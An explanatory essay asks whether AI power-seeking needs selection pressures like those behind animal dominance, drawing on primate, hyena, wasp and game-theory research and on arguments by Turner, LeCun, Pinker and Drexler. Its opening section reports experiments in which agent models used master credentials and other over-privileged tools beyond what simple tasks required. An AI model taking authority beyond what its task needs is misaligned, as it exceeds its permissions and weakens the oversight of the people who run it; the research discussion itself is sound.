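# Does power-seeking in AI require selection pressures like those that shaped dominance in animals?

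## The question and the ideas it rests on

Power-seeking in artificial intelligence is behaviour that gains or keeps power for an AI system. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, through resources, influence, options or continued operation. The nearest counterpart in animals is dominance, which biologists trace to competition for mates and resources over many generations. AI systems have no ancestors that fought over mates or food, so some researchers conclude that they will have no tendency to seek power. Others think the tendency can have other causes.

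Two cases illustrate the disagreement. The first is a chimpanzee community at Gombe National Park in Tanzania, which observers have followed almost daily since 1970. Young males there rise in rank by challenging the males above them. They reach their highest rank at about age 21, then fall as younger males beat them. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* (Foerster, Franz and colleagues, 2016) traced these changes in rank using 2,741 encounters among 22 males.

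The other case is an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Someone asks it to record that an employee has a new manager. It can do this with the ordinary personnel tool, which notifies the right people and leaves an audit trail, or with master credentials that let it rewrite every company directory at once. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks of this kind, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and gave them to eleven models. Six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of the tasks; three did so in fewer than 10%. Failures of the ordinary tools made this more common. When those tools returned temporary errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13,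 and switched after trying two in 35.

This is power-seeking in a limited sense. The agent takes more authority than it needs for a few simulated steps, and the experiment doesn't show it using that authority for anything further. But unlike a chimpanzee, the agent has no ancestors that won fights for dominance. Does behaviour like this, or a more serious form of it, require such a history?

### What might lie behind the behaviour

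In the study of animals, dominance is a lasting relation in which one individual regularly wins contests against another, and the other gives way. *DomArchive*, a collection of a century of published data on such contests, uses much the same definition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and defines one action as seeking more power than another if it leads to situations in which the agent has more of that ability. Money gives power in this sense, and a person under physical restraint has little. Unlike dominance, power does not require a second individual. A robot alone on an island could gain it by storing fuel.

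The definition doesn't specify a motive. An agent might have dominance as a terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. A male chimpanzee fighting for rank may be like this, since as far as anyone can tell he has no plan about offspring in mind. An agent might instead pursue power as an instrumental goal, because power helps it achieve something else. After getting an error from the personnel tool, it turns to the master credentials because they look more likely to work, and it would have no use for them once the manager's name was correct. Or the agent may have no goal concerning power. Small edits to a tool's name or description can change which tool a model picks, so an agent may pick the powerful one only because of how the tools are named or described.

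One experiment bears on which of these is at work. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models, adding a note to each tool that rated its authority from 1 to 10. Needless use of powerful tools fell, by as much as 19.3 percentage points on one model. Notes in the same format about response times had no such effect. An agent that valued authority for its own sake should have used the ratings to find powerful tools and chosen them more often. The result is therefore evidence against a terminal goal, at least in these models, although the notes called the rating a "cost", which itself hints that high numbers are to be avoided. The result does not distinguish an instrumental goal from an accident of wording. On most of the models, the notes mainly delayed the use of a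 powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once.

People who argue about "the will to power" in machines often mean different things by it. Showing that AI systems lack a chimpanzee's drive for dominance does not show whether they would seek power as a means to other goals. A system that gathers resources by accident can also do damage without wanting anything.

### What "requires" asks

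If power-seeking requires certain selection pressures, it cannot arise without them. Evidence from animals bears mostly on whether those pressures are sufficient to produce dominance, not on whether they are necessary. Even firm proof that competition for mates produced fighting among chimpanzees would establish only one route to such behaviour. There may be other routes, just as aircraft can fly although natural selection did not produce their wings.

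Even the claim that selection is sufficient needs conditions. Female chimpanzees at Gombe share a species and an evolutionary past with the males, yet Foerster and colleagues found that they queue for rank. Their positions change mainly as other females join or leave the hierarchy, and seldom because one female overtakes another. Selection in general did not guarantee fighting for rank, which was produced by a particular kind of selection acting on males.

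A programmer could write a program that grabs resources on explicit instructions, so power-seeking does not strictly require selection pressures. The claim worth debating is that training a system will not produce power-seeking unless something like the animal pressures is present or somebody puts the behaviour in on purpose. One clear counterexample would disprove this claim, and Turner and colleagues offer a possible one in a mathematical proof. They show that, for idealised agents that always choose the best available action, certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make power-seeking the best course under most goals. The proof does not rely on evolution, but it also does not directly cover trained systems, which they leave to future work.

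The agents with the master credentials are a different kind of possible counterexample. Someone who thinks selection pressures are necessary can reply that borrowing a powerful password is not the power-seeking people feared, or that a model trained on human writing has an evolutionary history through the people who wrote it. The second reply is more interesting because it concedes that the history need not be the system's own.

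Knowing whether power-seeking in AI requires selection pressures would not settle how likely it is. If it does require them, AI development might still create them, and any other cause that could produce power-seeking without them may turn out to be weak.

### Evolutionary cause and individual mechanism

Biologists distinguish between proximate and ultimate causes. The classic statement of the distinction is *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), in which the Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to leave, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that the warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that over thousands of generations its species had acquired a genetic make-up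 that responds to cues such as shortening days and cold air. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler lacked that make-up and stayed. Both explanations of the warbler's departure are true, and Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side meant proximate causes and the other ultimate ones.

The vocabulary has since become muddled. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, points out that biologists use "ultimate cause" both for the history behind a trait and for the function the trait serves, and recommends giving the term up. Safer terms are "evolutionary cause", for the history of selection, and "individual mechanism", for whatever produces the behaviour in the animal or machine now. Haig's complaint matters a good deal for AI, where a trait can serve a function without a history of selection for it. An AI system might pursue power because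 power is useful to it, even if no predecessor ever left more copies by having power.

Researchers can partly explain both what drives dominance in individual chimpanzees and why it evolved. In *The costs of dominance*, Muehlenbein and Watts (2010) measured hormones in 67 faecal samples from 22 adult males at Ngogo in Uganda and found more testosterone in higher-ranking males. Testosterone is a plausible part of the individual mechanism, though Muehlenbein and Watts think it may only strengthen existing patterns of aggression. The evolutionary cause is that dominance helps males father more offspring. *Signature Patterns of MHC Diversity in Three Gombe Communities of Wild Chimpanzees* reports that alpha males in Gombe's central community sire about 30% of the offspring, more than lower-ranking males.

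An AI system also has an individual mechanism, somewhere in its trained network. Researchers dispute whether a mechanism for seeking power can arise there without an evolutionary cause like the chimpanzee's. Mayr put a programmed computer in the same class as a migrating bird. Both can act with a purpose because a program directs them, but natural selection, which produced the bird's program, has no purpose. On that view, a program's origin does not determine whether the behaviour it produces has a goal.

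### What counts as natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population because variants that differ in heritable traits leave different numbers of copies. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
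3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

In a later version, which Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. The conditions don't mention genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would also work. Even molecules can meet them, as in a test-tube experiment Lewontin describes in which a mutant strand of RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical that slowed the original strand, which took 4.1 minutes to double. In conditions like these, the mutant comes to fill the mixture.

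Lewontin's conditions also don't require a struggle. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use, and one divides faster, selection is under way. The faster strain makes up a growing share of the flask without fighting the other or pursuing anything. So whether AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions is a separate question from whether it creates pressures like those that shaped dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich emphasise this distinction. Domestication, in which humans decide which variants to copy, can meet all three conditions while favouring docile animals.

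### How developers make current AI systems

Whether anything in AI development resembles selection depends on how developers build their models. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the stages that produce them.

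In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts what comes next at each point in an immense quantity of text, most of it written by people. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. In the usual method, gradient descent, the algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, moves the weight a little in that direction, and repeats. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The algorithm alters a single network throughout, rather than selecting among a population of rival networks that reproduce or die out.

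After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text but isn't trained for a particular task. Developers then refine it, in large part through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a scoring process assigns a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code works. Reward here is a signal that guides the adjustments. Whether a model ever comes to want reward, or the things that bring it, is a separate question.

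Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and they may add memory, tools and a web browser to turn it into an agent. People then decide which models to use and release. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, which can block even internal use. The company released Astra to businesses first, much as Anthropic had restricted access to its model Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A model's traits can also pass to later models, because developers sometimes train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a technique called distillation. The closest the process comes to selective breeding is this stage, where developers keep some models, build on them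 and drop others.

### Four positions

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do, and that systems which never went through natural selection had no need to evolve one. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others hold that capable agents will tend to seek power whatever their origin, because power is useful for almost any terminal goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Dan Hendrycks holds that AI development in a competitive economy already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and expects it to produce selfish and dominant systems. Others think that a model can pick up human motives, including the wish for power, from the text people wrote and the behaviour people chose to reward in training.

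## How biologists explain dominance in animals

### The pecking order

The best-known early account of dominance came from Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian who began watching hens at the age of ten. He learned to tell the birds apart and wrote down which hen pecked which when they competed for food. Some hens could peck all the others, while others were pecked by the whole flock. He described this *Hackliste*, or pecking order, in a 1922 publication. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reviews the century of research that followed, in which biologists found some kind of dominance hierarchy in nearly all animal societies.

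Strength explained only part of the pecking order among hens. According to *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022), two hens seemed to settle which ranked higher when they first met, and the ranking held unless a rare incident reversed it. Schjelderup-Ebbe also reported cycles, in which hen A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A.

Biologists now work out rank from many contests between pairs. *Male-biased dominance in greater bamboo lemurs (Prolemur simus)*, for instance, counts a contest as decided when only one animal submits, whether or not the other attacked. The results form a network of winners and losers. The hierarchy is linear if each animal beats every animal ranked below it, and steep if the chance of winning changes sharply with rank. Strauss and colleagues conclude that hierarchies across species contain fewer cycles than chance would produce. Finer comparisons between species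 are difficult because observers see no interactions between many of the possible pairs.

Dominance is a relation between two animals, so a hen at the top of one flock could be at the bottom of another, and any explanation of dominance has to cover the animals that yield as well as the ones that win. Mid-twentieth-century primatologists often took access to food or mates as a sign of dominance, but then found that neither matched the pattern of aggression very well. Biologists therefore have to test in each species whether high rank brings more food or more offspring.

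### Why animals give way

Fights between members of the same species seldom end in serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as behaviour for the good of the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that "limited war" also benefits individual animals. The simplest version of the argument is the Hawk–Dove game.

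Two animals meet over a resource that adds V to the winner's fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring. Losing an all-out fight costs C. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove displays but retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each can expect (V − C)/2. Two doves get V/2 each on average. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury costs 10:

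| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (4 − 10)/2 = −3 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

Whether hawks or doves do better depends on how common hawks are. If hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 0.4, where both earn 1.2. With only 20% hawks, a hawk earns 2.6 and a dove 1.6, so hawks leave more offspring and spread. With 60%, a hawk earns −0.2 and a dove 0.8, so hawks decline. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the general formula for this share as V/C, which applies when the loss from injury (C) is greater than the value of the resource (V). If the loss from injury were only 2, a hawk would do better than a dove against any opponent, and doves would disappear.

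In University of Kentucky's *Hawks & Doves*, each animal escalates with a certain probability. The same mix results whether 40% of the animals always escalate or every animal escalates in 40% of its contests. The population would do better if all were doves, because each would get 2, but a single hawk among them would get 4, so its strategy would spread. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can do better once everyone has adopted it.

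Hawks and doves know nothing about their opponents, and the game so far has no ranks. Real rivals differ in size or strength and can often tell which of them is stronger. Suppose the larger animal always wins a fight, and a third strategy is to escalate against smaller rivals and hold back against larger ones. In a population that follows this rule, an animal gets 4 in the half of its contests where it is larger and 0 in the other half, an average of 2, and no animal gets hurt. A hawk in that population gets 4 from smaller rivals but loses 10 to larger ones, an average of −3. A dove averages 1, because it shares with smaller rivals and gets nothing from larger ones. Neither hawks nor doves can spread in this population, and an animal benefits from yielding to a stronger rival.

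Funnel-web spiders appear to follow a rule of this kind when they fight over webs. Early in a contest they vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in mass, and the lighter spider then retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can turn it into a winner. Other animals carry a visible sign of fighting ability. In one species of paper wasp, females have black facial spots. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* reports that females with more broken spot patterns are better fighters and that rivals avoid them.

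Assessment turns into rank when the same animals keep meeting. The larger of two rivals will probably still be larger next week, so the same one wins again. An animal that remembers its opponent can skip the assessment as well as the fight. In another species of paper wasp, females learn the faces of their own species faster than other patterns. *Seeing life in the teeming world*, a review of perception in insects and their relatives, links this skill to the fights that establish the wasps' hierarchy, since a wasp that recognises a rival need not fight her again.

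The same reasoning applies whether V stands for the value of a mate, a meal or a nest site. The game explains why contests end in settled relations, but it takes the value of winning as given. Biologists have usually explained that value in terms of mating.

### Competition for mates

Charles Darwin proposed in 1871 that many male weapons and ornaments evolved because they helped males win mates. In 1948 the geneticist Angus Bateman bred fruit flies in small groups and reported that males varied more than females in how many offspring they had, and gained more offspring from each extra mate. Robert Trivers generalised the idea in 1972, arguing that the sex that invests less in each offspring competes for mates of the sex that invests more.

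An egg takes more resources to make than a sperm, and female mammals also carry and nurse their young. These demands limit how many young a female can raise, however often she mates. A male can keep having more offspring with each new mate, but every offspring has only one father, so the more one male fathers, the fewer are left for the others, and some males father none. Winning a contest for access to several females therefore adds more offspring for a male than winning a comparable contest does for a female. In the Hawk–Dove game, doubling the value of the resource from 4 to 8 while keeping the loss from injury at 10 raises the stable share of hawks from 40% to 80%.

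If the argument is right, females should compete harder where males do most of the caring. They do in seahorses, pipefishes and several birds (Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues, 2026, *The legacy of privilege*). Mating systems should also matter, because a male who can have only one mate has less to gain by beating his rivals. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* compared 18 human populations and found that the ratio of male to female variation in reproductive success was higher in polygynous populations, where men can have several wives, than in monogamous ones.

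The account also depends on high-ranking animals having more offspring. Strauss and colleagues report that they usually do, but that the strength of the link varies with factors such as how many females are fertile at once and whether subordinates can leave the group. Alpha chimpanzees at Gombe fit the usual pattern, siring more offspring than lower-ranking males.

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), the broadest test in people, combined 288 results from 46 studies that related a measure of a man's status (physical formidability, hunting ability, wealth or political influence) to a measure of his reproductive success. The overall correlation was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in reproductive success between men. The correlation was about the same among foragers (0.18),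 gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18). It was higher among herders (0.29), but that figure was based on only 15 results and the difference was not statistically significant.

The same method gave a much larger effect for male rank in other primates. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.80, but the results section gives 0.80 as a transformed value, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The primate figure covers only mating success, while the human average also includes fertility, surviving children and other outcomes. A fairer comparison is with human mating success in polygynous societies, where the effect was still only about 0.20.

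Part of the reason may be that human status is a mixture. People defer to a man because he can hurt them, which is dominance, or because he is skilled or generous, which anthropologists call prestige. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon, both are associated with higher fertility within marriage and more affairs, but only prestige is associated with lower mortality among a man's children, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. These are correlations, and good health might explain both a man's status and how many children he fathers. The findings fit the view that selection favoured a desire for status in men, but they don't show that it favoured a desire to dominate by force.

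### Hierarchies that females form

Competition for mates doesn't fully explain dominance, because some females that care for their own young also have strong hierarchies. Spotted hyenas are the best-known example. A cub takes the rank just below its mother's, through learning and her support. Daughters usually stay in the clan and keep that rank for life, while most sons leave and start at the bottom of another clan. High-ranking females eat first, choose the best dens, breed earlier and lose fewer cubs.

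Mosna and colleagues followed eight hyena clans in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater for 29 years and calculated an index of how unequally each sex reproduced. Males were more unequal in offspring per year (0.41 against 0.19 for females), as Bateman's reasoning implies. The sexes were about equally unequal in total offspring, but females were far more unequal in grandoffspring (3.53 against 1.91 for males). Half of all great-grandoffspring came from 6% of the females. The pattern reverses because rank is inherited, so a successful mother passes her advantages on to her daughters, who pass them on again. Female hyenas fight directly over rank, and their killing of one another's cubs is a leading cause of death among the young.

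Mosna and colleagues see the result as a partial rescue of the Darwin–Bateman account, since the sex with more unequal reproduction is the more competitive one when reproduction is measured over enough generations. The result does support the account to that extent, but the rank these females fight over brings food, dens and allies. Sexual selection works through success at gaining mates, and success at feeding cubs is a different way to leave more descendants.

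Dominance is more clearly separate from mating in paper wasps. Females mate before winter, store the sperm, and found nests in spring, alone or in small groups. *Novel Insights into the Ontogeny of Nestmate Recognition in Polistes Social Wasps* describes how co-founders form a linear hierarchy in which the top female lays most of the eggs and the others forage. Because these females already have the sperm they need, they compete over who lays eggs. Many subordinates are unrelated to the wasp whose young they feed. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* explains that joining a nest may still benefit them because dominant females often die, giving a subordinate a chance to inherit the nest.

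The Amazon molly is a small, all-female freshwater fish that reproduces by cloning, yet mollies chase and bite one another and form hierarchies. *Familiarity breeds aggression* (2019), from the German freshwater research institute IGB, describes an experiment on groups that had lived together for a day, a week or three weeks. When the researchers added a food source that a fish could defend, aggression rose in the one-day and one-week groups. The three-week groups were the most aggressive both before and after the food was added, even though their hierarchies had had the most time to settle. The researchers had expected those groups to be the calmest.

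Mollies are an imperfect test because females might still have some reason to compete for males. A female needs sperm from a male of a related species to start her eggs developing, although her offspring inherit none of his genes. The species also descends from a cross between two sexual species and could have inherited its aggression from them. Like the hyenas and wasps, mollies are products of natural selection, even if no contest over mates is involved. The three cases undermine the claim that dominance needs sexual selection in particular, but they cannot show whether it needs selection of any kind.

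### Males against females

Biologists long assumed that male primates dominate females. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, using 253 studies of 121 species. Nearly half of all recorded contests were between a male and a female. Among the 151 populations with usable counts, males won more than 90% of these contests in 17%, and females did so in 13%. In the other 70%, neither sex won that often.

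This seems to contradict *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* (Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari, 2023), which found that male-biased societies are the most common among primates. Much of the difference comes from where the cutoffs are set. A population in which males win 80% of contests with females has a male bias but falls into Huchard and colleagues' middle group. In their own data, females won an average of only 18% of contests with males in group-living species, compared with 92% in pair-living species.

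Huchard and colleagues compared five explanations, and one of the two with the most support concerns control over reproduction. Males dominate females more where they can keep other males away from them, as in species that live on the ground, where females have fewer ways to escape. This is especially true where males are more than 50% heavier than females. Where the sexes are the same size, females won a median of 84% of their contests with males. This explanation relies largely on sexual selection, because contests between males favor the large bodies and long canine teeth that males can then use against females.

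The other explanation with clear support is competition among females. Females dominate males more often in species where females don't tolerate other breeding females or drive them out of the group. On this view, selection made females competitive towards one another, and their dominance over males was a by-product. Alliances between females, which researchers had proposed to explain the high rank of female bonobos, did not predict female dominance across primates. These correlations point to promising causes, but the study mostly tested one trait at a time, and several of the traits tend to occur together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

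Some females also influence males without defeating them. A male cannot always fertilise a female by force, so a female who can refuse has something to bargain with. Biologists call this form of power leverage, and it does not involve dominance.

### How an individual comes to have a rank

Hormones are part of the mechanism behind dominance, as with testosterone in the Ngogo chimpanzees. Male Asian elephants compete for mates during musth, a periodic state that begins with a surge of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* describes the changes in body and behaviour that follow. Females have a similar mechanism. In all-female groups of *Astatotilapia burtoni*, an African cichlid fish, some females begin to defend territories, take on male-typical colours and court other females. These females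 have more androgens in their blood than their subordinates.

Such differences do not show that hormones cause rank, because winning can also change the body. Strauss and colleagues describe much of the physiology of dominant and subordinate animals as a response to the demands of their position. One way to isolate the effects of experience is to start with genetically identical animals.

Laskowski, Wolf and Bierbach (2016), in *The making of winners (and losers)*, did this with 36 Amazon mollies from a single clone. Each week for eight weeks, they paired every fish with a partner at least 20% larger or smaller, knowing that the larger fish would almost always win. A third of the fish won every pairing, a third lost every one, and a third alternated between winning and losing. The fish then spent 20 weeks alone before the researchers grouped them as adults in threes, with one fish of nearly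 equal size from each treatment.

In eight of the ten trios, the fish that had always won ranked first and the fish that had alternated ranked last. The effect of early wins evidently lasted five months, whereas most earlier studies of winner and loser effects had found that they faded within hours or days. The constant losers usually came second, ahead of fish that had won half their pairings, so rank cannot depend only on the number of past wins. This result is harder to explain, and it needs repeating because there were only ten trios. The experiment does establish that large differences in rank can arise among animals with identical genes.

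This kind of feedback can help create a hierarchy even if no animal aims for rank. An animal that attacks more readily after a win will win more often, and one that retreats more readily after a loss will keep losing. *Female emancipation in a male dominant, sexually dimorphic primate under natural conditions* (Izar, Fernández-Bolaños and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer model, DomWorld, in which this effect is enough to put some females above some males, although the females start out as weaker fighters. Huchard and colleagues' data only weakly supported this idea as an explanation of differences between primate species.

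Winner and loser effects probably do not account for the linear hierarchies seen in many species. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, examined small groups of hens and cichlids and concluded that differences between individuals cannot explain these hierarchies either. Social information seems to explain part of the pattern. Animals form more linear hierarchies when they can see the outcomes of their group-mates' contests, and Strauss and colleagues report that several brain regions respond to the rank of a familiar individual. Young hyenas learn their rank largely from how their mothers intervene, so a high-ranking hyena may owe her position more to her mother's support than to any unusual inclination to fight.

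### When hierarchies are strong and when they are weak

Female elephants show that dominance depends greatly on circumstances. African savannah elephants have clear hierarchies in which older, larger females win. Asian elephants eat a similarly broad diet, but dominance among their females appears weaker. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) compared a population in Sri Lanka with one in Kenya. It recorded 75 dominance interactions in 1,923 hours of close observation in Sri Lanka, and 264 in 1,161 hours in Kenya. Younger females beat older ones in 19% of contests in the Asian population, compared with 8% in the African one. Age still had some effect on who won, but the pattern of wins among individual Asian females looked no more orderly than chance.

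Their explanation is that female Asian elephants can avoid each other. The Sri Lankan site gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year, compared with about 350 at the Kenyan one, and its elephants have no dangerous predators apart from people. A female there who meets a rival at a water source can easily go elsewhere. Groups also form and split up freely, so any two females seldom meet often enough to establish a dominance relationship. Males of the species do compete, because they cannot find fertile females just anywhere.

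Chelliah, an outside researcher, told the environmental news site Mongabay (2016) that elephants might establish dominance through smells, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. Such signals could hide part of a hierarchy, but they are less likely to explain the whole difference between the two populations, because de Silva and colleagues counted every visible sign of dominance or submission in the Asian elephants and only aggression in the African ones. Still, a comparison of two populations cannot show which of the many differences between them matters.

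Theory and the better-documented cases point to two main conditions for a strong hierarchy. First, one individual must be able to keep others from a contested resource, such as a carcass, a nest or a group of fertile females. Grass that grows everywhere is hard to keep from others. Second, the same individuals must meet repeatedly, since a win over a stranger who never returns creates no lasting relation. Both conditions hold more strongly when leaving the group is difficult or risky. Chimpanzee communities, for example, split into parties whose membership changes, but a male normally spends his life in the community where he was born and faces the same rivals for years.

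Dominance seems to depend on whether an individual can shut others out of something they need, and a species' diet or habitat is only a rough guide to this first condition. African elephants eat plants that grow over wide areas but still have a hierarchy, perhaps because water is scarce. Linear hierarchies are common even among animals whose food looks too scattered to defend. Huchard and colleagues found that rainfall and the harshness of the climate did not consistently predict female dominance in primates.

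Circumstances can also change within an animal's lifetime. De Silva and colleagues warn that moving wild elephants to land already full of other elephants could cause crowding and competition, and they advise giving captive elephants enough space to avoid each other.

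## The case that a drive for power has to be selected for

In a 2019 article for Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argue that people fear power-hungry machines because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Primates are prone to this mistake, they argue, because intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank and have offspring. They suggest that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Field data support their example of female Asian elephants, which have weak hierarchies. But female African elephants, spotted hyenas and paper wasps all form clear hierarchies, so dominance is less specific to males than Zador and LeCun imply.

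Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and they argue that something else has to supply the goal. In animals, natural selection supplied it by building survival and reproduction into the nervous system as instincts. AI systems never went through that process, so the argument is that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun still expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a world war, though always under human command.

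### Where LeCun and Pinker stand now

The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a later social media post in which LeCun, then at Meta, made the same point about people. He wrote that the urge to dominate varies from person to person and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", and that the smartest person in a company is often not the boss. LeCun expects AI systems to surpass humans in every domain, but thinks people will design them to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

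LeCun's recent statements rely less on evolution. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists and their AI systems to a supervisor and PhD students, and says "we will still be their boss" even if the systems do better research. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he predicted systems that pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction, much as careful engineering makes aircraft safe. Brown University (2026) quotes him saying it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences.

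The design LeCun favours would make such predictions, using a model of the world to forecast the result of each possible action. A user specifies a goal, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Instrumental convergence applies more directly to a planner like this than to a chatbot. If LeCun's systems turn out not to seek power, that will probably be due more to the guardrails than to the absence of natural selection.

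The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar case since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which was adapted for the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He finds two fallacies in the fear of a robot takeover. One is treating intelligence as a boundless power that can solve any problem. The other is confusing intelligence with motivation, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that natural selection, a competitive process, happened to give one species both reasoning and a desire to beat rivals and amass resources. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

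In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for why this should stop at the human level. Progress in AI supports Alexander on that point. In 2018 Pinker called AI programs idiot savants that could hardly leap to problems outside their training, but an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This progress doesn't refute Pinker's argument about motivation, because that argument doesn't depend on how capable machines become.

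### The argument in steps

The reasoning that Zador, LeCun and Pinker share can be set out in five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. An intelligent system therefore seeks power only if something other than its intelligence gives it a motive to do so.
3. Such a motive arises only through a history of selection, in which individuals that had the motive left more descendants.
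4. AI systems have no such history.
5. AI systems will therefore not seek power, unless somebody deliberately gives them the motive.

Many people who fear AI accept premise 1. Bostrom's version is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He uses it to argue that a superintelligent machine might care only about making paper clips. Premise 4 is true at least in the sense that no ancestor of a language model fought over food or mates. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, because the conclusion doesn't follow if a motive for power can come from something other than selection.

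Zador and LeCun say little in defence of premise 3. They write that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which removes one reason to expect the instinct but doesn't show that only evolution could produce it. Evidence from animals can't show this either, because all animals evolved by natural selection.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers a better defence. A living thing has to keep taking in resources and repairing itself, or it dies. Natural selection eliminated organisms whose actions endangered them, and the survivors have internal mechanisms that reject such actions in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution added many more of these mechanisms, from pain to foresight, which together keep the animal striving to stay alive. Competition for scarce resources then favoured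 animals that also tried to control those resources and keep others away. A language model has nothing of the kind. Data centre staff keep its electricity on, and the model would do nothing to restore the supply if it failed.

Mechanisms this complex are unlikely to appear by accident in a system that never needed them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will have power as a terminal goal, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will pursue power as an instrumental goal, because a system that can work out what a task requires doesn't need a separate instinct to gather resources.

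### What machine learning selects

Premise 4 also needs restating, because training involves something like selection. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error that drives evolution. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, offers a more careful version in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). He accepts that selection pressures act on AI and asks what they select.

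Evolution selects whole organisms. One that dies too early contributes nothing to later generations, so self-preservation comes before every other trait. Machine learning selects weights, network designs, training procedures and datasets according to how well they help a system perform its tasks, not how long the system lasts. Even a poor intermediate version of a network is useful, because the training algorithm uses its errors to produce a better one. Improvements also spread between unrelated systems through papers and shared code, whereas bats and birds had to evolve wings separately.

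An AI system may have no lasting individual for a survival drive to protect. One application can use dozens of models for a brief job each, and copies of a model can pool what they learn, so the knowledge continues even though no particular copy does. Drexler points out that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. He calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and otherwise does nothing.

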